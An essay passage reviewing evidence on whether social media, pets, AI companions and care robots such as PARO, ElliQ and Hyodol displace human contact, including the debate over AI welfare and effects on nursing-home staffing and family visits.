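In the University of Kansas' *Study dispels notion that social media displaces human contact* (2018), Jeffrey Hall, who studies friendship and communication, argues that overusing social media isn't good for people, but that it isn't "bad in the way people think it is". He and two colleagues analysed a national survey of 2,774 members of Generation X, and separately asked 116 people about their social contacts and social media use as they went about their days. They concluded that social media wasn't crowding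 out time with close friends and family.

The national survey is less reassuring than that conclusion, because people who had joined social media by 2009 reported less direct contact with others in 2011. Selection could explain this, but it could equally explain findings that favour social media. The evidence from the smaller group is more relevant, because it concerns the people whose company matters most and follows them from hour to hour.

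Hall also ran his own trial, in which 135 people either used social media as usual or gave it up for one to four weeks. They recorded each day how they spent their time. The University of Kansas' *Study reveals how we spend our time during a social media fast* (2018) reports that work and housework took up some of the freed time, and that days with more of either were less pleasant. This fits Wallsten's estimate that online leisure takes about five times as much time from work as from socialising.

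Hall found that face-to-face time has fallen steadily in the United States, Great Britain and Australia, and that the decline began well before social media (University of Kansas, *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says*, 2022). Something else must have started the decline, although social media could still have prolonged it. In *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (2022), Hall and Liu conclude that social media most likely displaces other media, and that there is very little causal evidence that it displaces face-to-face time.

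Hall seems mostly right, at least about what one user gives up. Wallsten's 5% and the Instagram phone data both point to small losses. The strongest evidence against him comes from Castelo and colleagues, who removed far more than social media.

### Why leaving alone differs from leaving together

All these experiments took individuals offline while nearly everyone they knew stayed on. If social media has emptied the local pub, a person who quits for a month will still find it empty, and a trial will record little benefit from quitting. Social media could therefore have a large effect on a whole town even if these trials find small effects on individuals. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their results could differ if many users left at once.

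Angelo Antoci, Fabio Sabatini and Mauro Sodini modelled this kind of problem in *Online and Offline Social Participation and Social Poverty Traps* (2015). People in the model can see others face to face, combine this with social networking sites, or withdraw from social life. Taking part is worth more when more people do it, whereas the value of withdrawing doesn't depend on anyone else. Over time, people move towards whichever choice has been working best.

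A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows the trap. Suppose that an evening out is worth 10 points if everyone else goes out and proportionately less if fewer do, and that an evening at home is worth 4. If *p* is the share of people who go out, going out is the better choice when:

10 × p > 4, or p > 40%

In a town where half the people go out, an evening out is worth 5 points. That is more than staying in is worth, so more people go out until everyone does and each gets 10. If better home entertainment raises the value of staying in to 6, going out is worthwhile only when more than 60% of people do it. Since only half do, more people stay in until everyone is at home and each gets 6.

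Nobody in this town makes a mistake. People averaged 4.5 points when the new entertainment arrived and get 6 now, so surveys before and after would show that they were better off, but would not measure the 10 they were heading for. Anyone who went out alone would get nothing, so an experiment that took away one person's entertainment would seem to prove its value.

### Products that users wish away

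Economists often measure what a free service is worth by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. The questionnaire in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) lists several amounts and asks whether the respondent would leave Instagram for a month for each one. The researchers then randomly pick one in every hundred respondents and one of the amounts, and carry out the choice that person made for that amount. Since an answer can't change the amount on offer, people have no reason to exaggerate.

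In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which would usually be taken to mean that they benefit a lot from the platforms. But when the researchers asked about having other students at their university leave as well, users were willing to pay an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to be off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

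Both sets of answers make sense if much of the reason for being on a platform is that everyone else is there. A student who leaves alone misses the jokes and the invitations, but there is less to miss if everyone leaves. The payment students want for leaving alone therefore partly measures the harm of being left out, which the platform creates. Students without accounts would also pay for others to leave, so the platform harms some people who never signed up.

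The students were valuing a mass departure they had never experienced, and may have imagined it as more pleasant than it would be. Castelo and colleagues also found that people who worried most about missing out gained more than others from blocking mobile internet, even though their friends stayed online. If exclusion were the main drawback of leaving alone, as this account suggests, they should have gained less. But they could still receive texts and check Instagram on a laptop, so they weren't as cut off as a student who had deactivated an account.

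Australia's ban on social media for under-16s should provide a better test, because it applies to friends at the same time. Nowak points out in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (2026) that the ban began without clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right, teenagers might gain more from the ban than experiments on individuals would predict, as long as enough of them actually leave.

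People can also use a product more than they would like for reasons unrelated to their friends. In an experiment described by the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, researchers attributed 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems that habit made worse. Coordinating with friends wouldn't solve these problems, and an AI companion could cause them just as easily.

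### Nobody at the other end

Time on Facebook can include human contact, such as messaging an aunt or commenting on a neighbour's photograph. Someone who quits loses those exchanges but may gain others offline, so their total human contact could rise or fall. Time with an AI companion includes no human contact, so only contact that it leads to later can make up for any time it takes from other people.

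Companion apps don't connect users to other people, so they also create much less of the pressure to join that Bursztyn and colleagues found. People don't miss parties because they lack a companion app. A girl whose friends spend their evenings with companions loses some of their company, but she can't get it back by downloading one herself, as she might by joining Instagram if her friends were there. Antoci and colleagues describe this kind of loss, in which going out is worth less because others have stayed in.

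Kraut and colleagues found that the internet most helped people who already had social support. Someone with no one to write to can talk to an AI companion as easily as anyone else, so companions may comfort people whom earlier technologies served badly.

Antoci and colleagues were fairly hopeful about social networking sites because friends can reply to messages when they have time. Two busy people can therefore keep up a friendship even when they can't find a free evening in common. An AI companion can take up the spare ten minutes that someone might otherwise have spent writing to a friend.

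## Pets and whether care for non-humans comes at people's expense

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that attachment to machines would use up time and concern that people could have given one another. She counts any program that listens and talks to someone as a robot, so her argument covers AI companions. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she thinks nobody should build a robot with the moral standing of a person.

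Research on pet owners can test part of this argument. Owners give animals a great deal of time, money and affection, and researchers have been asking them about their friends, neighbours and loneliness for decades. If caring for non-humans generally leaves less for other people, owners' answers should reflect some of that loss.

### Bryson's argument

Bryson argues that time and attention are precious and that nobody should waste them on something of no consequence. She adds that people have only a finite amount of both for relationships, a point she takes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who estimated that a person can keep up about 150 relationships. She also argues that entertainment can use up the drive to socialise. Radio, television and computer games have each come closer to real interaction, and she suspects that this explains much of the loss of social capital that Putnam described.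 She argues that a robot, meanwhile, gains nothing from the attention. Its makers choose its goals, so it can't mind neglect unless they design it to. She concludes that people should spend time and money on robots in proportion to their usefulness, "but not much more".

To show that friends lose out, Bryson needs not only the limit on time but also the claim that machines satisfy the drive to socialise, so that people look for less company. Her evidence for this claim is mostly the decline of civic life in the age of television, and later studies only partly support television as the cause.

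Her test for whether an attachment to a machine is excessive is more careful than her title. She considers how much time and money someone gives the machine, and whether the benefits outweigh the opportunity cost, meaning the value of what they give up. She includes externalities in that cost by counting losses to anyone else whom the neglected activity would have helped.

Bryson accepts that isolated older people are healthier with companions such as dogs, and that even an excessive attachment to a robot may sometimes benefit both the owner and society. She worries about people who could see others but choose a robot because it is more predictable and less risky. They can turn it off when they tire of it, and delete its memory of anything embarrassing they did.

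### Whether pets replace human support

About 66% of American households have a pet, and more than three-quarters of dog and cat owners consider theirs a member of the family, according to the review *Furry Friends* (McConnell, Folmsbee and Aldstadt, 2025). The review also describes studies that McConnell and other colleagues published in 2011 as *Friends With Benefits*. Owners in those studies said they got as much support from their pets as from their parents or siblings, and more only from their best friends.

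The 2011 paper found no sign that owners who got more from their pets got less from their friends and relatives, as would be expected if pets were replacing people. Owners whose pets met more of their needs, such as belonging and self-esteem, were less depressed and less lonely, even after the researchers accounted for support from people.

This evidence is helpful but not strong. The study that looked most closely at how well pets met these needs had only 56 dog owners, nearly all of them women, so it could easily have missed a modest trade-off between pets and people. A cheerful person may also rate both their dog and their sister as supportive, which would hide such a trade-off.

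In the paper's experiment, 97 students completed randomly assigned tasks. They first wrote for five minutes about either a time when someone had rejected them or their morning routine. They then spent another five minutes drawing a map, or writing about why they liked their best friend or their favourite pet. Remembering a rejection lowered the wellbeing of students who then drew a map, but writing about a pet offset this effect as well as writing about a friend did.

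McConnell and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit of pets. But an owner who feels better may also have less reason to call a friend, and the researchers didn't measure what the students did that evening.

### Meeting the neighbours

*The Pet Factor* (Wood, Martin and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to measuring contact. It reports a telephone survey of 2,692 people in Perth, Australia, and the US cities of San Diego, Portland and Nashville. Of the pet owners, 86% had got to know people in their neighbourhood since moving there, compared with 77% of non-owners. After adjustment for characteristics such as age and education, the odds of having got to know people (the number who had divided by the number who hadn't) were 1.61 times as high for owners. When Portland was analysed separately, there was no clear difference between owners and non-owners.

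About half of owners had met someone through their pet, and about 27% had made a friend that way. Between 14% and 20%, depending on the city, had met someone they could talk to about a worry. One woman's cat stole socks from other houses, and she got to know people by returning them.

The odds of having met neighbours through a pet were about five times as high for dog owners as for other pet owners. Only 56% of dog owners walked their dogs, and their odds were about three times as high as those of dog owners who didn't.

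Sociable people may be more likely to get a dog and to stop and chat when they walk it. An owner who says they met a neighbour through the dog might eventually have met that neighbour at the shops. One of the researchers also worked for a pet nutrition centre, which had some interest in a favourable result. However, experiments that Wood and colleagues cite also found that people had more conversations when walking a dog than when walking alone. In another study, described by McConnell and colleagues, children in wheelchairs got more friendly glances and conversation when they had a service dog with them. Selection can't explain this difference, because the study compared the same children with and without a dog.

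Wood and colleagues found in their survey that pets can lead to new contact, but they didn't ask how much time owners spent with the friends and relatives they already had. An owner could meet six neighbours through a dog and still stay away from a brother whose flat doesn't allow animals.

### Loneliness and health

The evidence that pets make people healthier and happier is mixed. The psychologist Hal Herzog reviewed it and found that pet owners were sometimes better off than other people, sometimes no different and sometimes worse off. Herzog (2011), in *The Impact of Pets on Human Health and Psychological Well-Being*, concluded that a general "pet effect" was an unsubstantiated hypothesis. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Pet Owners Healthier and Happier?* he blames small and unvaried samples, poor comparison groups and reliance on owners' self-reports. Herzog (2021),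 in *Are pets as good for us as we think they are?*, still thought the research didn't match what most people believe.

*Pet's influence on humans' daily physical activity and mental health* (Martins, Soares and colleagues, 2023) combined 49 studies and found that pet owners had slightly better mental health than non-owners, by 0.07 standard deviations. The difference in physical activity was much larger, at 0.55, but results varied widely between studies, and those that measured movement with devices found a difference of only 0.18.

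Kretzler, König and Hajek reviewed 24 studies in *Pet ownership, loneliness, and social isolation* (2022). Before the pandemic, adults with pets were generally no less lonely than adults without them, but the two studies of social isolation found that owners were less isolated. One of these counted people as isolated if they had contact with others less than once a week. Pets may therefore do more to bring people into contact with others than to make them feel less alone, although two studies are very little evidence for this.

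Most studies from the pandemic linked pets to less loneliness among adults. But *Companion Animal Relationships and Adolescent Loneliness during COVID-19* found that loneliness rose more among young people with pets than among those without.

Selection is a serious problem in all this work and can bias the results in either direction. Owners tend to be better off, which makes pets look good for them. McConnell and colleagues report that 1% of pet owners died within a year of a heart attack, compared with 7% of other patients, but people well enough to look after an animal may be more likely to survive. Selection can also make pets look harmful, because lonely people may get one for company.

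*Does owning a pet protect older people against loneliness?* (Pikhartova, Bowling and Victor, 2014) used a panel study of 5,210 people in England aged 50 and over to try to tell whether owning a pet affects loneliness or is a response to it. People who were lonely in earlier surveys had 1.2 to 1.4 times the odds of owning a pet in 2010. But people who owned a pet in 2001 also had about 1.3 times the odds of being lonely in later years. Both links were mainly among women.

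The survey doesn't show that pets made these women lonelier. It didn't ask about loneliness in this way until 2004, so people who owned pets in 2001 may already have been lonely when they got them. A study that follows people over time needs to measure their loneliness before they get a pet to show whether it changed afterward.

*Short-term effects of pet acquisition and loss on well-being* (Mokos, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2025) compares people's wellbeing before and after their household got a pet. The data came from 2,783 Hungarians who answered a survey three times between March and October 2020 and hadn't joined because of an interest in pets. In 65 cases, the household got a pet between surveys. These people became more cheerful at first, but there was no overall effect on their wellbeing. The 21 who got a dog seemed to become less calm and less active, though most of the changes in this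 small group were too uncertain to rely on. Many may not have chosen the dog or looked after it, since only 12% of those who gained a pet lived alone.

Randomised trials avoid these problems but are rare, because few people will let a researcher decide whether they get a dog. In one trial that McConnell and colleagues describe, stockbrokers with high blood pressure were randomly assigned to adopt a pet or not. Those who adopted had lower blood pressure under stress. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial that counted visits to friends.

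### Dogs in place of children

The argument that pets take the place of people is most serious when the people are children. In *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997), the psychologist John Archer asked why people love pets when, in theory, an animal that spends food and effort on another species should leave fewer descendants. Of several explanations, he preferred the one that pets exploit responses that evolved for human relationships, especially those between parent and child, much as cuckoo chicks exploit the birds that feed them. A puppy's babyish features attract care, and owners keep giving it because they attribute thoughts and feelings to the animal.

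Archer also argued that some owners get more satisfaction from a pet than from people, because the pet's affection seems unconditional. Bryson has a similar fear about robots. If Archer is right, people don't need to mistake a dog for a child to care for it like one, and telling them that a machine has no feelings may do little to weaken their attachment.

Some owners put animals before people. Mokos and colleagues cite a representative survey in which 16% of Hungarian dog owners regarded their dogs as "furry kids" and 12% considered them more important than anyone else. In *Dogs and cats as sources of companionship and emotional support*, a study of pet owners in vulnerable circumstances, 90% named an animal as their main source of support. But many of these owners may have lost touch with friends and family before they came to rely on the animal.

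Laura Gillet and Enikő Kubinyi reviewed research on dogs as child substitutes in *Redefining Parenting and Family* (2025). They accept that in societies where people have fewer children and weaker family networks, dogs can meet some of the desire to look after someone. However, they think only a small minority of owners treat a dog like a human child, and that most choose a dog partly because it demands less commitment than a child. A couple who want that smaller commitment may not have been planning to have a baby anyway.

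In 2022 Pope Francis called it selfish for couples to keep dogs and cats instead of having children. Birth rates have fallen in many countries where pets have become more common, but this can't show that one caused the other. High rents and later marriage could lead people to have fewer babies and also make them more likely to get a dog. If a couple get a dog because they can't afford a child, they would be childless even without the dog.

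Comparing the number of homes with pets to the number with children is no more informative. According to McConnell and colleagues, 66% of households in the United States have pets and 39% have children. Based on those figures alone, the share with both could be anywhere from 5% to 39%. Many of the homes with a pet but no child must also belong to parents whose children have grown up.

Better evidence would come from following similar couples, some of whom got a dog for reasons unrelated to their plans for a family. A law that forced landlords to accept pets might create such a comparison. Researchers would have to follow the couples until they were past having children, because a dog might delay a first baby without reducing how many children they eventually had.

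### Is care a fixed quantity?

Whether caring for one creature leaves less for another depends on what care means. Time and money are limited, and close relationships need both. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Robin Dunbar found in 2015 that people with a romantic partner tended to have fewer other close relationships. If a new partner can displace friends, a companion that takes two hours every evening might do so too.

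Empathy also seems to be limited partly by people's willingness to empathize. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Daryl Cameron and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards showing pictures of other people. For one deck they had to describe the person, and for the other they had to try to feel what the person felt. Across 11 studies with about 1,200 participants, people chose the empathy deck only 35% of the time on average, and those who found empathy more effortful avoided it more. But they chose it more often after the researchers told them they were good at it, which shouldn't happen if people have a fixed stock of empathy.

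Some people also care about strangers without caring less for their families. Psychologists often measure this by asking how much money someone would give up so that another person receives a set sum. The answers usually fit a simple curve:

v = V / (1 + k × N)

Here *N* is social distance, from 1 for the closest person in someone's life to 100 for a near-stranger, and *v* is the amount they would give up for the person at that distance. *V* is the amount they would give up if distance made no difference, and *k* is how steeply their generosity falls with distance. If *V* is £80, someone with a *k* of 0.05 gives up £76 for their closest friend and £13 for a stranger, while someone with a *k* of 0.01 gives up £79 and £40. The second person gives three times as much to the stranger and slightly more to the friend.

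Kruti Vekaria and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2017 among people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. The donors were about as generous as other people to those closest to them, but their generosity fell much less as the relationship became more distant. In each choice, though, participants were giving up their own money. They never had to choose between a stranger and a sister, which is the choice that worries Bryson. The study shows that wider concern needn't come at the expense of friends as long as the giver is willing to pay.

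Feeling concern for animals seems to extend to people and the environment rather than reduce concern for them. McConnell and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which vegetarians and vegans responded more strongly than meat-eaters to pictures of human and animal suffering, though sensitive people may be more likely to give up meat, so the diet needn't have caused the difference. In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, people who read an invented article about pets saying that animals have rich emotional lives then expressed more concern for the environment than people who read one saying that animals have none. However, feeling concern takes very little time or effort, and it is much easier to feel it for both animals and the environment than to divide a day between a pet and a relative.

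Bryson is therefore right about time, but probably wrong if she means that affection is limited too. An owner can love a dog without loving their friends any less, but may still see those friends less often.

### Concern for the AI itself

A related dispute is over whether people should worry about the welfare of AI systems. In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, warned about what he called "seemingly conscious AI". He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but thought companies could soon build ones that seemed conscious enough for people to campaign for their rights and even citizenship. He feared this would weaken people's ties with one another and distract them from the needs of humans, animals and the natural world. He wanted companies to build AI that is useful to people without seeming to be a person.

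The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarised a similar argument that debating robot rights draws attention and resources away from marginalised people whom AI systems already harm. This argument concerns the attention of researchers and governments rather than the time people spend with friends. The worry is reasonable because that attention is limited, but it needs evidence that the attention would otherwise have gone to marginalised people.

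Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues set out the opposing case in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), arguing that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have enough agency to matter morally. They accept that caring about systems that feel nothing could take resources from people and animals, but warn that wrongly denying concern could let people harm a very large number of beings that matter. They recommend that companies start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, but don't ask anyone to treat today's chatbots as people.

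Bryson had already answered an earlier version of this argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He thought people should err on the side of caution with anything that seems to act intentionally, because dismissing a being that can feel would be a grave mistake. She replied that such caution has drawbacks too. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she argues that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would owe anything. This would avoid both problems, but only if developers knew which designs to avoid and all agreed to avoid them.

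Much of the disagreement is about how much harm it would do to deny concern to an AI system that matters, compared with giving concern to one that doesn't. If wrongly denying concern would do nine times as much harm as wrongly giving it, giving it makes sense whenever the chance that the system matters is above 10%. If the two would do equal harm, the chance has to be above 50%. The evidence on pets bears on the harm of misplaced concern, which is smaller if that concern mostly adds to what people already feel and larger if it takes up time and money they would have spent on others.

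Concern for AI and time spent with it don't always go together. Someone can talk to a companion for three hours a night while believing that it feels nothing, and a philosopher can worry about its welfare without ever using one. So persuading users that a companion isn't conscious might do little to get them back in touch with friends they have stopped calling.

### Why a dog differs from a chatbot

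A dog leaves some of its owner's needs for other people to meet. It can comfort someone whose marriage is ending, but unlike a chatbot, it can't discuss the divorce, so its owner still has a reason to call a friend.

Dogs also need looking after, and much of the human contact they bring comes from that work. In one study that Martins and colleagues include, older dog owners walked for 22 minutes more a day than similar people without dogs. That time has an opportunity cost, but the owner spends it around other people. A chatbot doesn't need walking, and using one in a park gives strangers no reason to stop. A user looking at a phone is probably also harder to approach.

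The fairest comparison with AI companions may be pets that stay at home. In Wood and colleagues' survey, owners of these pets were much less likely than dog owners to have met neighbours through them. Robotic pets also remove most of the remaining chores. But even an indoor cat creates some need for other people. One man in Portland got to know his neighbours when they offered to look after his cats while he was away. Someone with an AI companion can go on holiday without asking anyone for help.

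## Companion machines in the care of older people and children

A pet owner mostly decides how to divide the day between the dog and other people, but a nursing home resident who can't go out alone, or a three-year-old, depends on others for company. A companion machine can therefore change how much human contact the resident or child gets by changing what those others do.

A companion machine might fill hours when nobody would have come anyway. It might take work off carers, who could then spend the time with the person they look after. It might also give relatives and institutions a reason to provide less human company. These effects can occur together. For example, a robotic seal could occupy a resident who had no visitor due, let a nurse finish her records, and reassure a son who then skips his Sunday visit.

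### The argument over replacing people

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow expected robots to do older people mostly harm. They argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robots can't give real care or affection, and that using them would reduce the human contact older people have left. They objected even to robots that clean floors, because a resident may chat with a human cleaner. They also doubted that care homes under pressure to cut costs would spend any savings on human company for residents.

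Amanda and Noel Sharkey were more hopeful in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). They listed loss of human contact as one of six ethical concerns about robots in elder care, along with deception and loss of privacy. But they thought well-chosen robots could make older people less dependent and give them more chances to see others.

The usual reply to the Sparrows is that many older people would otherwise have no company. Kim Young-bun, a 79-year-old South Korean who lives alone, had so little conversation that her mouth "almost felt stale from not speaking", according to Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026). Her AI doll now talks to her all day, and it would be hard to argue that it has taken human conversation away from her.

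The reply that nobody would have come anyway is convincing for a particular person on a particular day, but it is weaker as a defence of a policy, because the people who set the budget partly decide whether anyone comes. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) warns that governments and companies could use robots to avoid harder reforms, such as raising care workers' wages and supporting people who want to stay at home. If they do, their decision to buy robots will be the main reason nobody comes.

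### Robotic seals and dogs in nursing homes

Experiments in nursing homes have mostly measured whether residents feel better. In one, described in Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008), geriatric medicine professor William Banks and his colleagues divided 38 residents of three homes into three groups. One group spent half an hour a week with Sparky, a living dog, another spent the same time with Aibo, Sony's robotic dog, and the third got no visits. After seven weeks, both groups with a dog were less lonely than the third, and the researchers found no clear difference between Sparky and Aibo.

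With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference between the dogs. A bigger problem is that Marian Banks, one of the researchers, brought the dog to the resident's room each week, so the study compared a dog and a human visitor with no visit at all. Residents became attached to both dogs, but the strength of their attachment didn't explain how much their loneliness fell. Perhaps they liked having a visitor. A group that Banks visited without a dog would have helped to settle this.

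Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, came closer to testing the machine by itself. They studied PARO, a robot that looks like a baby harp seal, weighs about as much as a newborn and responds to touch and sound. They randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 participants who had dementia, to one of three conditions. In some homes, an assistant gave each participant a PARO and left them alone with it for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks. In others, participants got the same seal with its robotic features turned off, so that it was only a plush toy. Participants in the remaining homes received their usual care.

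After ten weeks, people looked at PARO, the robotic seal, much more than at the plush one (a standardised effect of 0.61) and talked to it more (0.29). Compared with usual care, PARO slightly increased signs of pleasure (0.20) and slightly reduced the agitation seen on video (0.12), but care staff's ratings of agitation showed no difference. PARO had no clear advantage over the plush toy in mood or agitation, so much of the comfort may come from holding something soft, which costs far less than a robot.

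Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do “robopets” impact the health and well-being of residents*, reviewed 19 studies of robotic animals in care homes. Residents and staff often said that the robots eased loneliness, but the trials taken together showed no clear effect on it. PARO reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations. Some residents, relatives and nurses disliked the robots.

A few studies looked at residents' contact with other people. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes an 18-month study of 30 residents. Some had sessions with PARO, a robotic seal, and others with a stuffed lion. Both groups interacted more with staff. In a controlled trial described in *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care*, PARO improved residents' communication with nursing home staff. A robotic seal on a resident's lap gives a passing nurse something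 to talk about, much as a service dog did for children in wheelchairs.

But a stuffed lion seems able to do this too. Moyle and colleagues also recorded how much people used the object to engage socially, and the working seal did not outperform the plush toy by a statistically significant margin. Even if sessions are livelier, residents don't necessarily have more company over the whole day, because a nurse who stops to admire the seal at three o'clock may feel less need to look in at five.

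Testing whether a machine can replace company would require comparing it with a person. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*. They gave 45 hospital patients two one-hour sessions with PARO, a robotic seal, and 42 others the same amount of time with a research assistant. They measured pain, agitation and interactions with the seal. However, time with the assistant was itself human contact, and agitation scores cannot measure the loss of that contact.

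### ElliQ in New York

ElliQ is a lamp-like talking device for older people who live at home rather than in a care home with staff. It starts conversations on its own. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, supplies it to New York's Office for the Aging, which had placed about 750 of the devices by the time of a Hoodline report (2026). The agency says that active users interact with ElliQ about 37 times a day, for roughly 23 minutes in total, and that loneliness fell by about 95%.

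The usage figures are fairly reassuring about how much of a person's time these machines take up. Use totals 23 minutes scattered across a day, which leaves plenty of time for visitors, though some users may not have any. Interactions average 37 seconds, so many must be greetings or reminders.

The loneliness figure is much harder to believe. Small's *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (2026) reports that it covers people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, so it leaves out anyone who disliked the device and gave up in the first month. ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), a trade notice, refers to unpublished data from a pilot that the agency ran with the manufacturer. The figure may mean that 95% of continuing users said they felt less lonely, which is very different from a 95% fall in loneliness. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older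 New Yorkers* (2024) makes the claim alongside figures on how often people talked to ElliQ, but heavy use doesn't show that users are less lonely.

Although New York is a public body, its figures aren't independent, because it chose ElliQ and has a stake in the product's success. The figures also cover exchanges with ElliQ, not calls or visits from people.

ElliQ can call people for help in an emergency. Fortune (2023) describes a widow who fell and called out. The device rang her neighbour and then her daughter, who lived in another state. A daughter who knows the device will do this may worry less, but she may also ring less often to check. How much her mother loses depends on what those calls were like, and she loses little if they lasted a minute and covered only whether she had fallen.

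### Hyodol dolls in South Korea

Hyodol is a soft, childlike doll that talks to older people using ChatGPT and a set of prepared lines. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use in South Korea, some privately owned and others in nursing homes or on loan from local governments. Firstpost reports a price of $1,800, which would pay for an hour's home visit every week for more than two years if a visitor cost $15 an hour. Some people might reasonably prefer the doll because it is there all day. But a council that buys one is choosing it over the visits, even if it never considers them.

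Most of the evidence on how the Hyodol doll affects families is indirect. Firstpost mentions a hospital study in which the burden on the guardians of dementia patients fell, and Hyodol lists a randomised trial in which family caregivers assessed the doll. Relief for exhausted caregivers is a real benefit that a survey of users would miss. But a lighter burden could mean either that caregivers find the same hours with their relative easier or that they spend fewer hours with them.

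Ten social workers who had helped introduce Hyodol were also positive about it in interviews. They saw users regularly, which is an advantage over a questionnaire, but they had probably hoped it would work. Oh Sun-hwa, a nurse quoted by Malay Mail, had seen the doll significantly ease depression in people living alone. She also feared that relatives would visit less if they thought a device was caring for their parents. Her fear is plausible, but these accounts include no data on how often relatives visited.

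The effects are hard to separate in the case of one of her patients, Bang Chun-ja, who is 78. Bang has limited contact with her daughter and spent hours alone after back surgery. She now says she prefers the doll to people because it never hurts her. The doll filled time when nobody was visiting, but it may also have made her less willing to look for human company.

Hyodol's designers wanted users to feel needed, so the doll asks them to hold its hand or share a snack. When they come home, it can say that it waited all day and would like to go along next time. Many users will find this sweet. Someone who half believes it may feel guilty about going out, which is a problem for people who already spend too much time indoors.

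### Whether robots free staff to spend time with residents

Supporters of care robots often argue that machines will do the chores and leave the human part of care to people. The best evidence for this comes from Japan. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, 2024) surveyed nursing homes in 2020 and 2022 and found that homes with more robots had more staff and kept them longer. As robots took on a larger share of particular tasks, care workers put more effort into what the researchers call "human touch" tasks.

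The link between robots and staffing was small. In their summary for the Cato Institute, the economists report that 10% more robots was associated with about 0.3% more caregivers. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots, which alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 extra caregivers or nurses. Robot use was also linked to fewer bed sores and less use of restraints, although robots that help people move around were linked to more falls.

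Well-run homes may be better at buying equipment and at keeping staff. In a separate study of 857 homes in 2017, the same economists tried to account for this by using regional differences in government subsidies for robots. They estimated that adopting robots raised the number of care workers by about 28%. But all of the growth was in workers on flexible, often part-time contracts, and the survey didn't record hours. If a home replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers, its headcount would rise but residents would get the same amount of time with staff.

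Very few of these robots were companions. Only 2.8% of the homes had a communication robot, while 14.9% had a monitoring robot. The results are therefore much better evidence about monitoring devices such as bed sensors than about companion robots such as PARO.

In a Japanese government survey, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. This is the closest evidence to a count of human visits. Fewer visits are probably an improvement at night, since a sleeping resident gains nothing from a worker shining a torch from the door. During the day, a check often includes a short conversation, so fewer visits may mean less human contact.

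Suppose that sensors save the staff of one unit 40 minutes of checks a day, and that 10 of those minutes had been conversation. Residents gain contact only if staff spend more than a quarter of the saved time talking with them. If the home uses the saved time for paperwork or cuts a shift, residents together lose 10 minutes of conversation a day, even though the home looks more productive.

The anthropologist James Wright found that some robots don't save time. He spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried out a lifting machine called Hug, a PARO and a humanoid robot called Pepper. In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, an interview about his fieldwork, he explains that staff had to clean, store, update and move the machines, which displaced some of their communication with residents. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's observation that staff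 also had to explain the robots repeatedly to residents and watch them constantly during use.

The care workers rejected the lifting machine even though more than 80% of them had back pain, partly because they felt it was disrespectful to move someone "like a piece of luggage". They were happy to keep records on iPads, and the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners. The Sparrows objected to these machines, which may be the ones most likely to give staff time for residents.

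Wright's account covers a single home with fairly crude robots. It still fits with the surveys better than it first seems to, because a bed sensor works while the nurse is elsewhere, whereas a companion robot often needs someone beside it. When the Taipei Times columnist watched Pepper lead an exercise class, a human handler was doing the same movements next to the robot.

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested whether PARO helps when staff are less involved. Staff in six Japanese group homes put the seal on a table, announced it and then mostly left residents alone with it for an hour, once a week in some homes and three times a week in others. After a month, the burden that staff reported from residents' symptoms had fallen by 3.3 points more, on a 60-point scale, in the homes with three weekly sessions.

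This result is encouraging but uncertain. The pandemic stopped the trial early, leaving only 85 participants, and no home went without PARO. The staff who rated the burden could see how often the seal was used, and PARO's inventor was one of the researchers. The scale measures how troublesome symptoms are for staff, so it can't show whether staff used an easier afternoon to spend time with residents.

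### What relatives do when paid help arrives

Economists have spent decades studying a similar question, whether families do less when someone else is paid to care for an older relative. The best-known evidence comes from the National Long-Term Care Demonstration, an American experiment in the early 1980s that randomly assigned more than 6,000 frail older people either to a programme that arranged and expanded care at home or to the services they would have had anyway. Liliana Pezzin, Peter Kemper and James Reschovsky (1996) analysed the results in *Does Publicly Provided Home Care Substitute for Family Care?* and found that the programme reduced the total care given by family and friends only slightly.

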